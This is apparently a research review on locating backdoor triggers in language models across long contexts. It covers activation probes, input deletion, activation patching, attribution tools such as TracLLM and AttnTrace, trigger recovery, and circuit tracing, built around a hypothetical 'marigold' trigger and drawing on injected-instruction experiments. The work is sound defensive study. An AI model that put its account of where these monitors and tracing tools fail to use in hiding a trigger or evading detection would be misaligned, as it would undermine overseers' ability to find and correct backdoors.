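$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_j s_j, \qquad \text{rolling} = \max_t \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} s_j$$

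where *w* is the length of a short window. Suppose "marigold" scores 8 and every other token scores 0. The mean is 0.04 in a 200-token input and 0.00008 in a 100,000-token one, so the signal practically vanishes. The maximum is 8 in both, but a single error anywhere is enough to cause a false alarm. With a window of ten tokens, the rolling score is 0.8 at either length, and one stray token counts for less.

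Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested these choices at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not backdoors. They trained most of the probes on short inputs and set each alarm threshold using only short inputs. The long tests placed a request before, after or within a large body of code. The harmless long inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens.

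Some of their probes use attention, meaning they learn how much weight to give each token's score. The rolling version applies these weights within ten-token windows.

| Probe | Short harmless inputs flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention over the whole input | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
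| Trained with attention, maximum | 1.88% | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| Attention, rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |

The results closely match the arithmetic. Averaging missed nearly every long attack, while taking the maximum caught them all but flagged almost half of the harmless long inputs. Kramár and colleagues say that attention over the whole input causes too many alarms in long contexts, but in their results it raised no false alarms and missed most attacks. Rolling windows performed nearly as well as the probe trained on long inputs, which cost 22 times as much to train.

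The errors in the fourth row must also have been far from independent. Even if the short inputs had been 10,000 tokens long, independent errors at their 1.88% rate would imply a rate of about 82% at 900,000 tokens, well above the measured 44%.

These numbers don't show whether a signal can reach the far end of a long context. A probe that scores every token can detect the malicious request at the request's own position, and later text can't change the activations there. The reported error rate also combines the three placements. For a backdoor, a pooled probe might similarly detect "marigold" at its own position. That would help an auditor, and might even locate the trigger, but it would not test whether the signal had reached the answer.

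### A test that isolates distance

None of the experiments above varies the distance to a backdoor's trigger while keeping everything else fixed. To test this, researchers would use a single model and first confirm that its backdoor works with the trigger "marigold" 500, 3,000 and 12,000 tokens before the point of measurement. They would then train one probe at 500 tokens and apply it unchanged at the two longer distances.

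The test also needs matched "daffodil" inputs of the same length and, for a two-part trigger, inputs with only half the trigger. A probe that scores high on "marigold" without "teapot" is detecting one of the words rather than the coming payload. Triggered inputs on which the payload fails to appear are also useful. If the probe still scores high on those, it is probably detecting the trigger, whether or not the model acts on it. One reader of Anthropic's post suggested that a model might keep tracking its trigger even after further training had removed the bad behaviour.

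Researchers should report both the AUROC at each distance and the false alarm rate at the original threshold, because one can change while the other stays the same. Suppose triggered inputs score about 5 and clean ones about 1 at the training distance, with the threshold at 3. If a longer context adds 3 to every score, the AUROC stays the same, but clean inputs now score about 4 and nearly all of them cause false alarms. The clean set also has to be large, because even if 100 clean inputs produce no alarms, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 3%.

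Training a second probe from scratch at each distance would help explain a failure. The table gives the likely explanation for each result at 12,000 tokens, assuming the payload still appears at that distance.

| Original probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The signal has the same form at both distances |
| Fails | Works | The signal arrives in a different form |
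| Fails | Fails | The signal has not reached this token, or a linear probe can't detect it |

Researchers could distinguish between the two possibilities in the last row by keeping the text of the answer fixed and applying probes at several points, from the last token of the prompt to the token just before the library sentence. If the score rises only near the end, the model probably collects the signal late. If the score never rises but the sentence still appears, the signal must take a form these probes can't detect.

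## Locating the trigger by changing the input or the activations

A probe can warn that the library sentence is coming without revealing that a word 3,000 tokens earlier is responsible. To find that word, researchers change the text or the model's activations and measure what happens to the payload. They usually keep the answer fixed, so that the model can't write something different and blur the comparison. If *y* is the closing sentence and *x* is all the text before it, they can score an input by the log-probability of the sentence:

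$$F(x) = \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_j \log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

This score can drop well before the sentence stops appearing, so it registers effects that a simple count of payloads would miss.

### Changing the text

The simplest test removes one passage at a time. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, compare it with the opposite test, which gives the model one passage and nothing else from the context. For passage *i* in context *C*, with the user's instruction kept in place, the two scores are

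$$s_{\text{delete}}(i) = p(y \mid C) - p(y \mid C \setminus i), \qquad s_{\text{alone}}(i) = p(y \mid i)$$

In the running example, deleting "marigold" should make the closing sentence much less likely, while deleting a line of the pasted document should have little effect. Deleting a long passage also shortens the input, which could itself weaken a backdoor. Replacing the passage with neutral text of the same length avoids this problem.

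### Changing the activations

Activation patching replaces activations inside the model. It needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the cause under study. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes building such pairs as the practical bottleneck for many methods. With a planted backdoor, the matched training examples already provide a template for these pairs.

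To make one patch, researchers run the "marigold" prompt and store the residual stream at every layer and position. They run the "daffodil" prompt and record its score. Then they run the "daffodil" prompt again, overwrite the vector at one layer ℓ and one position *t* with the stored "marigold" vector, and let the later layers continue from there. The share of the effect that this one vector restores is

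$$R_{\ell,t} = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{daffodil}}}{F_{\text{marigold}} - F_{\text{daffodil}}}$$

If the scores are −2 with "marigold", −12 with "daffodil" and −4 after the patch, the vector restores 80% of the effect.

Inserting a "marigold" vector into the "daffodil" run tests whether that vector is enough to restore the payload. The reverse swap tests whether the "marigold" vector is necessary for the payload.

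Repeating the patch across layers and positions can show the signal's route. An early-layer patch at the code word's position restores the behavior completely, because it amounts to changing the word. Patches there stop working in later layers, once attention has copied the relevant information to other positions. If the signal travels directly, patches just before the closing sentence start to work at the same layer. If it is relayed, there is a range of layers in which patching either of these positions restores little, but patching some token between them restores much more.

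The results depend on what researchers use as the replacement, as the Gaperon experiments showed. Seth and colleagues cite evidence that this choice can reverse the ranking of competing methods.

### Estimating the effect with gradients

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. It multiplies the difference between the two stored vectors by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when the vector changes slightly:

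$$\hat{A}_{\ell,t} = \left(h^{\text{marigold}}_{\ell,t} - h^{\text{daffodil}}_{\ell,t}\right) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right|_{\text{marigold}}$$

Seth and colleagues give a formula of this kind for the connections between components and say that one forward and backward pass covers every connection.

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, but a backdoor behaves more like a switch. Suppose the payload's probability is a logistic function of an internal signal that is 6 with "marigold" and −6 with "daffodil". The probabilities differ by 99.5 percentage points, but the gradient at 6 predicts a difference of only 3 points because the curve is almost flat there.

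Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at *m* points on the line between the two vectors:

$$\hat{A}^{\text{IG}}_{\ell,t} = \left(h^{\text{marigold}}_{\ell,t} - h^{\text{daffodil}}_{\ell,t}\right) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right|_{h^{\text{daffodil}} + \frac{k}{m}(h^{\text{marigold}} - h^{\text{daffodil}})}$$

With enough points, the estimate in this example approaches 99.5, at roughly *m* times the cost.

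Researchers also apply integrated gradients to the input itself. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) moves each token's embedding from that of a padding token to its real value, then combines the token scores within each segment. Integrated gradients can be badly wrong on long inputs. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that the method gave early tokens far too much influence and obscured "Columbia", the word that mattered in its example. This is likely because blended embeddings are unlike any real text and because models attend heavily to the first few positions regardless of content. If a trigger were at the top of a system prompt, this bias would make the method appear to have located it.

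*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with the tokens of interest masked, without using blended inputs, and compares the two runs at every operation. It replaces the ordinary gradient, which is the slope of a curve at one point, with the slope of the straight line between the two measured points. The tokens' contributions therefore add up exactly to the measured change in the score. In the logistic example, it would give the full 99.5 points.

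### Two parts, or two copies

When a trigger has two parts, the effect of adding or removing one part depends heavily on whether the other is present. In Tong and colleagues' Mistral model, the payload appeared on 0% of inputs with neither string, 3.03% with only the earlier one, 0.87% with only the later one, and 99.05% with both.

| Change | Effect on the payload rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
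| Remove the earlier string from the full trigger | −98.18 |
| Remove the later string from the full trigger | −96.02 |
| Add the earlier string to a clean input | +3.03 |
| Add the later string to a clean input | +0.87 |

Removing the strings one at a time from a prompt that contains both identifies each as part of the trigger, but adding them one at a time to a prompt that contains neither identifies almost nothing. Activation patching should behave similarly. Inserting one string's activations into a run with neither string would have little effect, so researchers should start with a run that contains one string and insert the activations of the other.

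The Shapley value combines the two views by averaging a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. This gives (3.03 + 98.18)/2 = 50.6 points for the earlier string and (0.87 + 96.02)/2 = 48.4 points for the later one. Together they make up the full 99.05 points.

Gradients have the same problem. If the rule is a product *ab*, where each factor goes from 0 to 1, the gradient at (0, 0) gives neither factor any credit. At (1, 1) it gives each factor the whole effect, which counts the effect twice. Integrated gradients give each factor half, and DeltaTrace also splits the joint effect of a product equally.

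BKI also deletes words, but it missed both strings in this model, probably because it scored each message on its own.

Deleting one part of the input at a time can miss a trigger that appears more than once. If the trigger word "marigold" appears twice and either copy is enough, removing one has no effect, but adding one to a clean input produces the whole effect. Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction five times into long documents and used each method to pick five suspicious passages. Only 17% to 21% of the passages picked by deleting one at a time contained the instruction, compared with 94% to 98% of those picked by testing each passage alone.

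In another experiment, two different texts had to work together. Testing each passage alone found 14% of the malicious texts in one kind of attack and 36% in another, whereas TracLLM found 95% and 91%. These texts contained instructions or false information that any model could read, so the experiment didn't involve a planted backdoor, but the same logic applies to copies and parts of a trigger.

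### The cost of searching

Testing every vector in a 32-layer model with 4,000 positions takes 32 × 4,000 = 128,000 single patches. With 100,000 positions, the number rises to 3.2 million. Each run also processes 25 times as much text, so the total computation grows at least 625-fold. Finding two redundant copies by removing pairs of tokens would take even more runs, since 4,000 positions contain about 8 million pairs.

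Searching by halves takes far less compute when the trigger is a single word. Researchers replace half of the context with neutral text and check whether the payload stops. If it does, the trigger was in that half; otherwise, it is in the other. They then split the half containing the trigger and repeat the test, which takes about 12 rounds for 4,000 tokens and 17 for 100,000. Alternatively, they can keep one half and replace everything else, but the two methods give different results when the trigger has several parts or copies.

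| Trigger | Replace one half | Keep only one half |
|---|---|---|
| One word | Payload stops for one of the halves | Payload appears for one of the halves |
| Two parts, one in each half | Payload stops for both halves | Payload appears for neither half |
| Two copies, one in each half | Payload stops for neither half | Payload appears for both halves |

A search that keeps only one half of the input therefore misses a split trigger, because neither half activates the backdoor alone. A search that replaces one half and never checks the other finds at most one part of the trigger. Researchers can recover both parts by searching each half while leaving the other intact, which takes a few dozen tests instead of about a dozen. If each half contains a full copy of the trigger, the replacement search fails because replacing either half leaves a copy that still activates the backdoor.

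TracLLM extends this idea to triggers of unknown structure. It divides the passages into groups, scores each group in combination with the others, keeps the best *K* groups, splits each in half, and repeats. With Shapley scores, the number of model runs grows with the logarithm of the number of passages. Wang and colleagues prove that this search finds every responsible passage if there are at most *K* of them and either all are necessary or any one is enough. Tong and colleagues' Mistral model comes close to the first case, though half triggers occasionally activated its backdoor. The proof doesn't cover a backdoor that stops working simply because the search has shortened the context.

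### Tools that trace an answer to passages

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention instead of repeated deletion. It scores each passage by averaging the attention from the answer to the five tokens in that passage that receive the most. When several passages push the model towards the same answer, they share the attention and each looks less important. AttnTrace therefore repeats the measurement on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the scores.

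The next table compares methods on documents with five inserted copies of an instruction. Each cell gives precision (the share of named passages that were malicious), then recall (the share of malicious passages that the method named). The column headings give the average document length in words.

| Method | 10,614 words | 11,214 words | 18,409 words | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one passage | 0.19, 0.15 | 0.17, 0.13 | 0.21, 0.18 | 182–464 |
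| One passage alone | 0.98, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.77 | 0.95, 0.83 | 4–5 |
| Average attention | 0.81, 0.64 | 0.77, 0.63 | 0.72, 0.64 | 2–3 |
| TracLLM | 0.98, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.77 | 0.96, 0.84 | 359–645 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99, 0.78 | 0.99, 0.81 | 0.96, 0.85 | 19–44 |

Recall is lower than precision partly because one inserted instruction can overlap two passages, which leaves more than five passages to find. The better methods remain accurate in the longest documents. But the columns differ in type of text (meeting transcripts, encyclopedia paragraphs and stories) as well as length, so the results can't show how accuracy changes with distance.

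AttnTrace also worked when instructions were split into four pieces. It found 77% to 87% of the malicious passages when it returned five passages, and 88% to 98% when it returned ten.

These tests are easier than tracing a planted backdoor for two reasons. First, the malicious passage can be found without tracing its effect across a distance, since testing each passage alone works almost as well here as AttnTrace. That method might find "marigold", but it would not show that the word influenced an answer 3,000 tokens later. Second, the inserted text is an explicit instruction, such as "output this answer", which any capable model can interpret. This is why Wang and colleagues could use a small Llama model to trace answers written by GPT-5 and still find 92% of the malicious passages, about as many as when Llama traced its own answers. A substitute model without the backdoor would not have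 learned to respond to "marigold".

DeltaTrace finds a smaller share of the relevant text as the number of causes grows. In one set of tasks, the model had to retrieve several facts hidden among distractors, and the tool could select only 10% of the input tokens. Its selection covered 67% of the relevant text when there were two facts to retrieve, 47% when there were four, and 14% when there were eight. The coverage of a method based on altering parts of the input fell from 39% to 1%. The fixed 10% limit may account for some of the decline, because more facts take up more tokens. DeltaTrace can also follow signals through a hybrid model's recurrent memory, which attention weights don't capture.

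### Following a chain of replies

In a conversation, an attribution tool may correctly trace a piece of text to the previous reply but miss something earlier that the reply depended on. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) addresses this by repeating the attribution. The method finds the turns that best explain the text, then the turns that best explain those, until it reaches a user or system message. For a tool result, it goes back to the call that requested it.

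A single pass found 11% to 38% of the original sources, and the repeated search found 82% to 94%. These percentages measure agreement with source maps that language models drew up and people partly checked. Tang and colleagues warn that these maps are not the model's internal causal graph. Most of the conversations also came from a different model than the one used for the tracing.

This approach suits a payload that continues over several turns, where the fifth library sentence may depend mainly on the fourth. But Tokengeist explains all of each earlier reply, including the irrelevant parts. If the fourth reply is mostly about eggs, the search may trace the text about eggs back to the user's question and miss "marigold". Explaining only the library sentence at each step would be a better test. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps. At the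 default settings of three turns per step and eight steps, the final step alone could involve 3⁸ = 6,561 branches. Merging branches that reach the same turn keeps the actual number much lower in a short conversation.

### Recovering a trigger that is not in the text

Tracing assumes that the trigger is somewhere in the input. In ContextBench, the method is instead given the unwanted behaviour and must write a trigger that produces it. Graham and colleagues include models that respond to passwords, to news headlines from 2023, or to signs of an audit. Their search uses gradients to suggest token replacements, keeps those that make the behaviour more likely, and penalises unnatural text.

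If neither word of a two-word trigger does much alone, changing one token at a time gives the search almost no signal. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that a search using single-token edits can get stuck, and they add a language model that proposes larger changes. Trying every pair of tokens is rarely feasible, since a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens has about 2.4 billion ordered pairs. Khilar cites a competition in which gradient-based methods recovered only about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled sentences at random.

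An edit can also succeed without being the planted trigger. In one of ContextBench's story tasks, the method had to make "rash" a likely description of a healthcare plan. It added medical symptoms to the story, which made the word likely in its medical sense instead of the intended one.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger by comparing the suspect model's weights with the base model's. For every token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on that token. Ranking tokens by this score alone is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the training data contains. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out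 most. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", this was "ledger".

The evidence comes from a synthetic task and models of at most about a billion weights, and the method fails when someone trains the model specifically to evade it. Its success on ordinary backdoors is still impressive, but it doesn't show that anyone has traced influence through a context, because the method never receives one. It would return "ledger" whether the word was 30 or 12,000 tokens from the answer, missing from the prompt, or present in a prompt where the backdoor had failed.

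Weight reading could still reduce the number of runs needed to trace a trigger from thousands to a handful. If it suggested "marigold", researchers could search the prompt for that word, replace it, and check whether the payload stopped. That test would supply the causal evidence.

### A fair score for tracing

A fair comparison would measure how often a tool finds the known trigger position at each distance *d*, using the same amount of computation *B*:

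$$H_B(d) = \frac{1}{|S_d|}\sum_{x \in S_d} \mathbf{1}\left[t^*(x) \in \text{Top}_k(x; B)\right]$$

*t*\*(*x*) is the trigger's position, and Top<sub>k</sub> is the set of *k* tokens the tool ranks highest. *S*<sub>d</sub> contains only inputs on which the payload appears with "marigold" and disappears with "daffodil", so the tool isn't penalised when the backdoor fails.

*k* should be a fixed number of tokens, not a percentage of the input. Selecting 10% of the input means 400 tokens in a 4,000-token prompt but 10,000 in a 100,000-token one, which is too many to locate the trigger usefully. With *k* = 10, random guessing would succeed 0.25% of the time at the shorter length and 0.01% at the longer one. Tools that return whole passages would need a larger *k*, and researchers should then use that larger value for every tool.

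The computation limit matters just as much, since without one a slow method could look robust to distance only because its users used more computation on long inputs. A limit of 16 million processed tokens allows 4,000 runs on the shorter prompt, enough to test every position once. On the longer prompt it allows only 160 runs, which is plenty for a search that repeatedly halves the prompt but would cover only 0.16% of positions if they were tested one at a time.

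Researchers should also run each tool on the "daffodil" prompts, using the library sentence as the text to explain. If the tool ranks "daffodil" as highly as it ranked "marigold", it is responding to the word's position rather than to the trigger. This control would expose the bias towards early tokens that *Jacobian Scopes* describes.

For a two-part trigger, a full hit should require finding both parts, and each part should also have its own hit rate. If the context contains redundant copies of a trigger, researchers need to decide beforehand whether finding one is enough. A length trigger has no position to find, so researchers need to test the whole input, for example with the position-stretching that Wen and colleagues used.

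## What circuit tracing shows when influence passes through attention

A tool that ranks "marigold" first has found the trigger text, but not the steps between that word and the library sentence. Circuit tracing is meant to show those steps in an attribution graph, which covers one prompt and usually one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard method and applies it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

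### Building the graph

The feed-forward parts of a transformer are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of these parts using features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. If *x* is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations *a* and the reconstructed output *ŷ* are

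$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

Replacing the feed-forward parts with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the small model, this replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They add back the transcoder's reconstruction errors as fixed terms, and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model's output on that prompt matches the original's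 exactly, but the two models may still compute it differently.

With those values fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a*<sub>s</sub> is the source's activation. The effective weight *w* adds up every path from source to target that runs through attention heads and residual connections without passing through another feature.

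The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If *Ã* is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

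$$B = \tilde{A} + \tilde{A}^2 + \tilde{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \tilde{A})^{-1} - I$$

By default, circuit tracing keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

### The library sentence as a graph

Researchers first have to choose which token of the closing sentence to explain. "Library", predicted after "The", is a better choice than "The" itself, which could begin almost any sentence, or "six", which follows fairly easily from the words before it.

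Suppose a feature for the code word "marigold" has an activation of 5 at that word's position. From the position of "The", one attention head puts half of its attention on the code word. The head's value and output transformations turn each unit of the feature into 0.8 units of input to a later feature that promotes the word "library". The effective weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the edge between the two features is 5 × 0.4 = 2. The graph would show a path from the token "marigold" through these two features to the output "library".

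Such a graph would identify the right word 3,000 tokens back and give a plausible account of what it contributed. But the calculation takes the attention weight of 0.5 as given. If the head had given the code word only 1% of its attention, the edge would have been 0.04. The graph doesn't show why the head attended to this word among thousands of others, and that selection is a large part of what makes a distant trigger work.

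Holding the attention fixed can also make the graph misleading, for example when the head passes on the same signal for any flower name but attends strongly only to "marigold".

| Word in the system prompt | Attention weight | Signal available to the head | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| marigold | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| daffodil | 0.01 | 8 | 0.08 |

In the graph for the "marigold" prompt, the edge would come from a general "flower name" feature, because that is what the head passes on. With the weight fixed at 0.5, "daffodil" would appear to contribute 4 as well. The graph would show the right position but the wrong property of the word. Researchers could detect the mistake by patching the key and the value separately. Replacing the code word's key with that of "daffodil" would stop the payload, while replacing its value would change nothing.

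Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary prompts. In one prompt, which mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B without showing how the model determined that this option was correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that this limitation makes many of their graphs essentially useless.

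The graph also leaves out inactive features. "Marigold" might work partly by suppressing a feature that would otherwise have ended the reply after the advice about eggs, and that feature would have no node. Ameisen and colleagues expect that the main way to find such features will be to compare pairs of prompts, such as the "marigold" and "daffodil" ones.

### Explaining the attention scores

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. Because an attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, it splits into contributions from pairs of features if each residual stream is a sum of features:

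$$q_t \cdot k_i = \sum_m \sum_n a_m\, a_n \left(v_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_n\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here *m* runs over the features at the attending position *t*, *n* runs over those at the earlier position *i*, *v* is a feature's direction, and *W*<sub>QK</sub> combines the head's query and key transformations. In the running example, the largest term might pair a "reply is ending" feature at "The" with a "marigold" feature at the code word, which would supply the missing explanation of why the head attends there.

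Researchers also need to know which attention heads carry each edge. The number of possible sequences of heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and involves at most one attention step. However, contributions through the feed-forward parts are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt under study.

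On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only in the attention-score computation of 3–10% of the heads. Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads, probably because later heads otherwise compensate. A backdoor trigger could be just as hard to switch off if other heads can also carry its influence.

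For long contexts, the main limitation of this method is that it explains the attention score but not the final attention weight. The score of "marigold" could have the same explanation at any context length, but its weight shrinks as more tokens compete with it. The other tokens' scores explain that drop. Kamath and colleagues can compute those too, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Rotary encoding is also a problem, because the features don't represent the distance between the tokens. The worked examples are all short prompts, so they don't test either problem at a distance of thousands of tokens.

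Other researchers simplify attention itself. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes replacing attention layers with simpler heads, only a few of which are active at once. This produced a clear graph of how a two-layer model continues a repeated sequence, but the model was too limited to show much else. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further to remove most of its attention connections. To account for 90% of the attribution along an edge, the sparser model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original. In one case, five heads carried a signal from position 5 to position 8, compared with more than forty in the original. Applying this training to a backdoored model might change the trigger's route, so the resulting graph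 might not describe the original backdoored model.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the labelling of attribution graphs, but it also treats attention weights as constants, so it leaves attention unexplained. Its results do show why labels should take distant text into account. In passages of 128 tokens, the preceding eight tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. Someone who used only nearby words to label a neuron active near the closing sentence might never connect it with "marigold".

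### How a relay disappears from the graph

A standard graph can fail to distinguish the direct route from the relay route. If a relay involves no transcoder features, the effective weight adds all its paths into one edge from "marigold" to the answer. The edge would look the same if a head had attended directly to the code word.

If the relay tokens do have active features that carry the signal, the relay appears as many separate nodes, and pruning may remove them. Suppose 3,000 relay tokens share an influence of 0.3 equally, so that each has 0.0001. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) used an attribution threshold of 0.01 to trace how a model detects software flaws. A threshold at that level would remove every relay token, although together they carry 30% of the influence. A single edge with the same influence would survive, because it would be 30 times the threshold.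 Arora and colleagues' default threshold, 0.5% of the quantity they are explaining, would also remove the relay.

Ameisen and colleagues' rule gives a different outcome because it depends on cumulative influence. Suppose 20 strong nodes hold the other 0.7. The rule keeps these first, then adds 1,000 relay nodes to bring the total to 0.8. Because the relay nodes have equal influence, the choice of which 1,000 to keep is arbitrary, and the resulting graph would be hard to read. If the strong nodes had held 0.8 of the influence and the relay 0.2, the rule would have removed the whole relay.

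Kamath and colleagues' layer-by-layer graphs should make a relay easier to see, because they divide a long attention path into single steps. But dividing the path also turns one strong edge into thousands of weak ones, which pruning is more likely to delete. One solution would be to add up the influence of similar nodes, or of all the nodes in a passage, before pruning. ADAG groups similar neurons automatically, but only after discarding the weak ones.

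The amount of computation required creates a similar problem. At 235 active features per token, a prompt of 4,000 tokens has 940,000 active features and one of 100,000 tokens has 23.5 million. Building a full graph requires a separate backward pass through the model for each active feature. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues suggest starting from the output and repeatedly expanding only the most influential nodes found so far. This should work well if "marigold" has a strong edge to the answer, but if the signal comes through thousands of weak relay nodes, the search may stop before it expands any of them.

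Selecting tokens in advance also saves computation. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) consider full graphs of long reasoning too computationally intensive, so they build a small graph for each sentence, using tokens that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement changes what follows. This suits their purpose of checking whether written reasoning matches the model's internal computation. But only features at the selected tokens in the sentence can be sources, so a code word in the system prompt would be missing from the graph unless researchers added it.

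### Errors in the replacement model

An error node has no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph this affects. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that passes only through features. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, weighted by the node's influence.

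On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. The replacement scores are lower than the completeness scores because errors accumulate along a path, which makes a signal that passes through several features harder to trace than one that reaches the answer in a single step. If 80% of the input at each step is traceable, only 41% (0.8⁴) of the influence is traceable over four steps.

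Better transcoders have raised these scores, sometimes only slightly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a transcoder that can use more features in some layers than in others. Its replacement score was 0.04 higher and its completeness score 0.008 higher than those of a version with the same total number of active features but a fixed number per layer. The comparison covered 100 prompts, which the paper calls a substantial evaluation given how much computation each graph takes.

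A backdoor may produce unusually large errors. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what made a model refuse a harmful request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The rare letter combinations that Tong and colleagues used as triggers might cause the same difficulty. Even if the trigger is an ordinary word like "marigold", a transcoder trained on clean text is unlikely to learn a feature for the planted rule. The Gaperon autoencoder trained without triggers had a similar weakness.

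Circuit tracing would have its best chance if researchers trained the transcoder on the backdoored model and included triggered prompts in the training data. But that would use information that someone looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have. The training also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a transcoder with five million features on a model with nine billion weights.

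### Checking the graph against the model

High scores show that features account for most of the graph, but the model may still work differently from what the graph shows. To check, Ameisen and colleagues disabled features in the original model and compared the results with the graph's predictions. Over 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same small changes in the original model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

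These tests keep the attention weights fixed, so they could not detect the mistake in the "flower name" example. With the weight held at 0.5, the original model would respond as the graph predicts. Researchers could run each test twice, once with attention fixed and once with attention free to change. A large difference between the results would suggest that the feature works mainly by directing attention.

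Researchers can also test a whole circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains. Seth and colleagues list three ways to disable the outside components: set them to zero, give them their average values, or give them values from another prompt. This choice can reverse the ranking of two circuits. Suppose the score of the library sentence is the sum of a contribution from the trigger heads, which is 6 with "marigold" and 0 with "daffodil", and a contribution from a general language component, which is 5 on every prompt. Circuit A contains all the trigger heads and nothing else. Circuit B contains the general component and half of the trigger heads, which contribute 3 with "marigold".

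| Values given to components outside the circuit | Score with circuit A | Score with circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | 8 |
| Average over equal numbers of "marigold" and "daffodil" prompts | 11 | 9.5 |
| Values from the "daffodil" prompt | 11 | 8 |

The full model scores 11. Circuit B looks better when the outside components are set to zero, because circuit A then runs without the general component. With the other two methods, the general component still contributes 5, and circuit A reproduces the full score. The "daffodil" values are best for tracing a trigger because they remove only what differs between the two prompts. Setting components to zero instead tests whether the circuit could produce the sentence without the rest of the model.

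### No direct test of distance so far

A limited search found no study that ran circuit tools on a backdoored model at several trigger distances. The Gaperon studies come closest, because they trace a known trigger and test the proposed mechanism with interventions. *LLM Forensics* is, to its authors' knowledge, the first study to map features in backdoored language models with sparse autoencoders and test their roles causally. But the trigger distance in these studies is zero, so they provide no evidence about how well circuit tools trace distant triggers.

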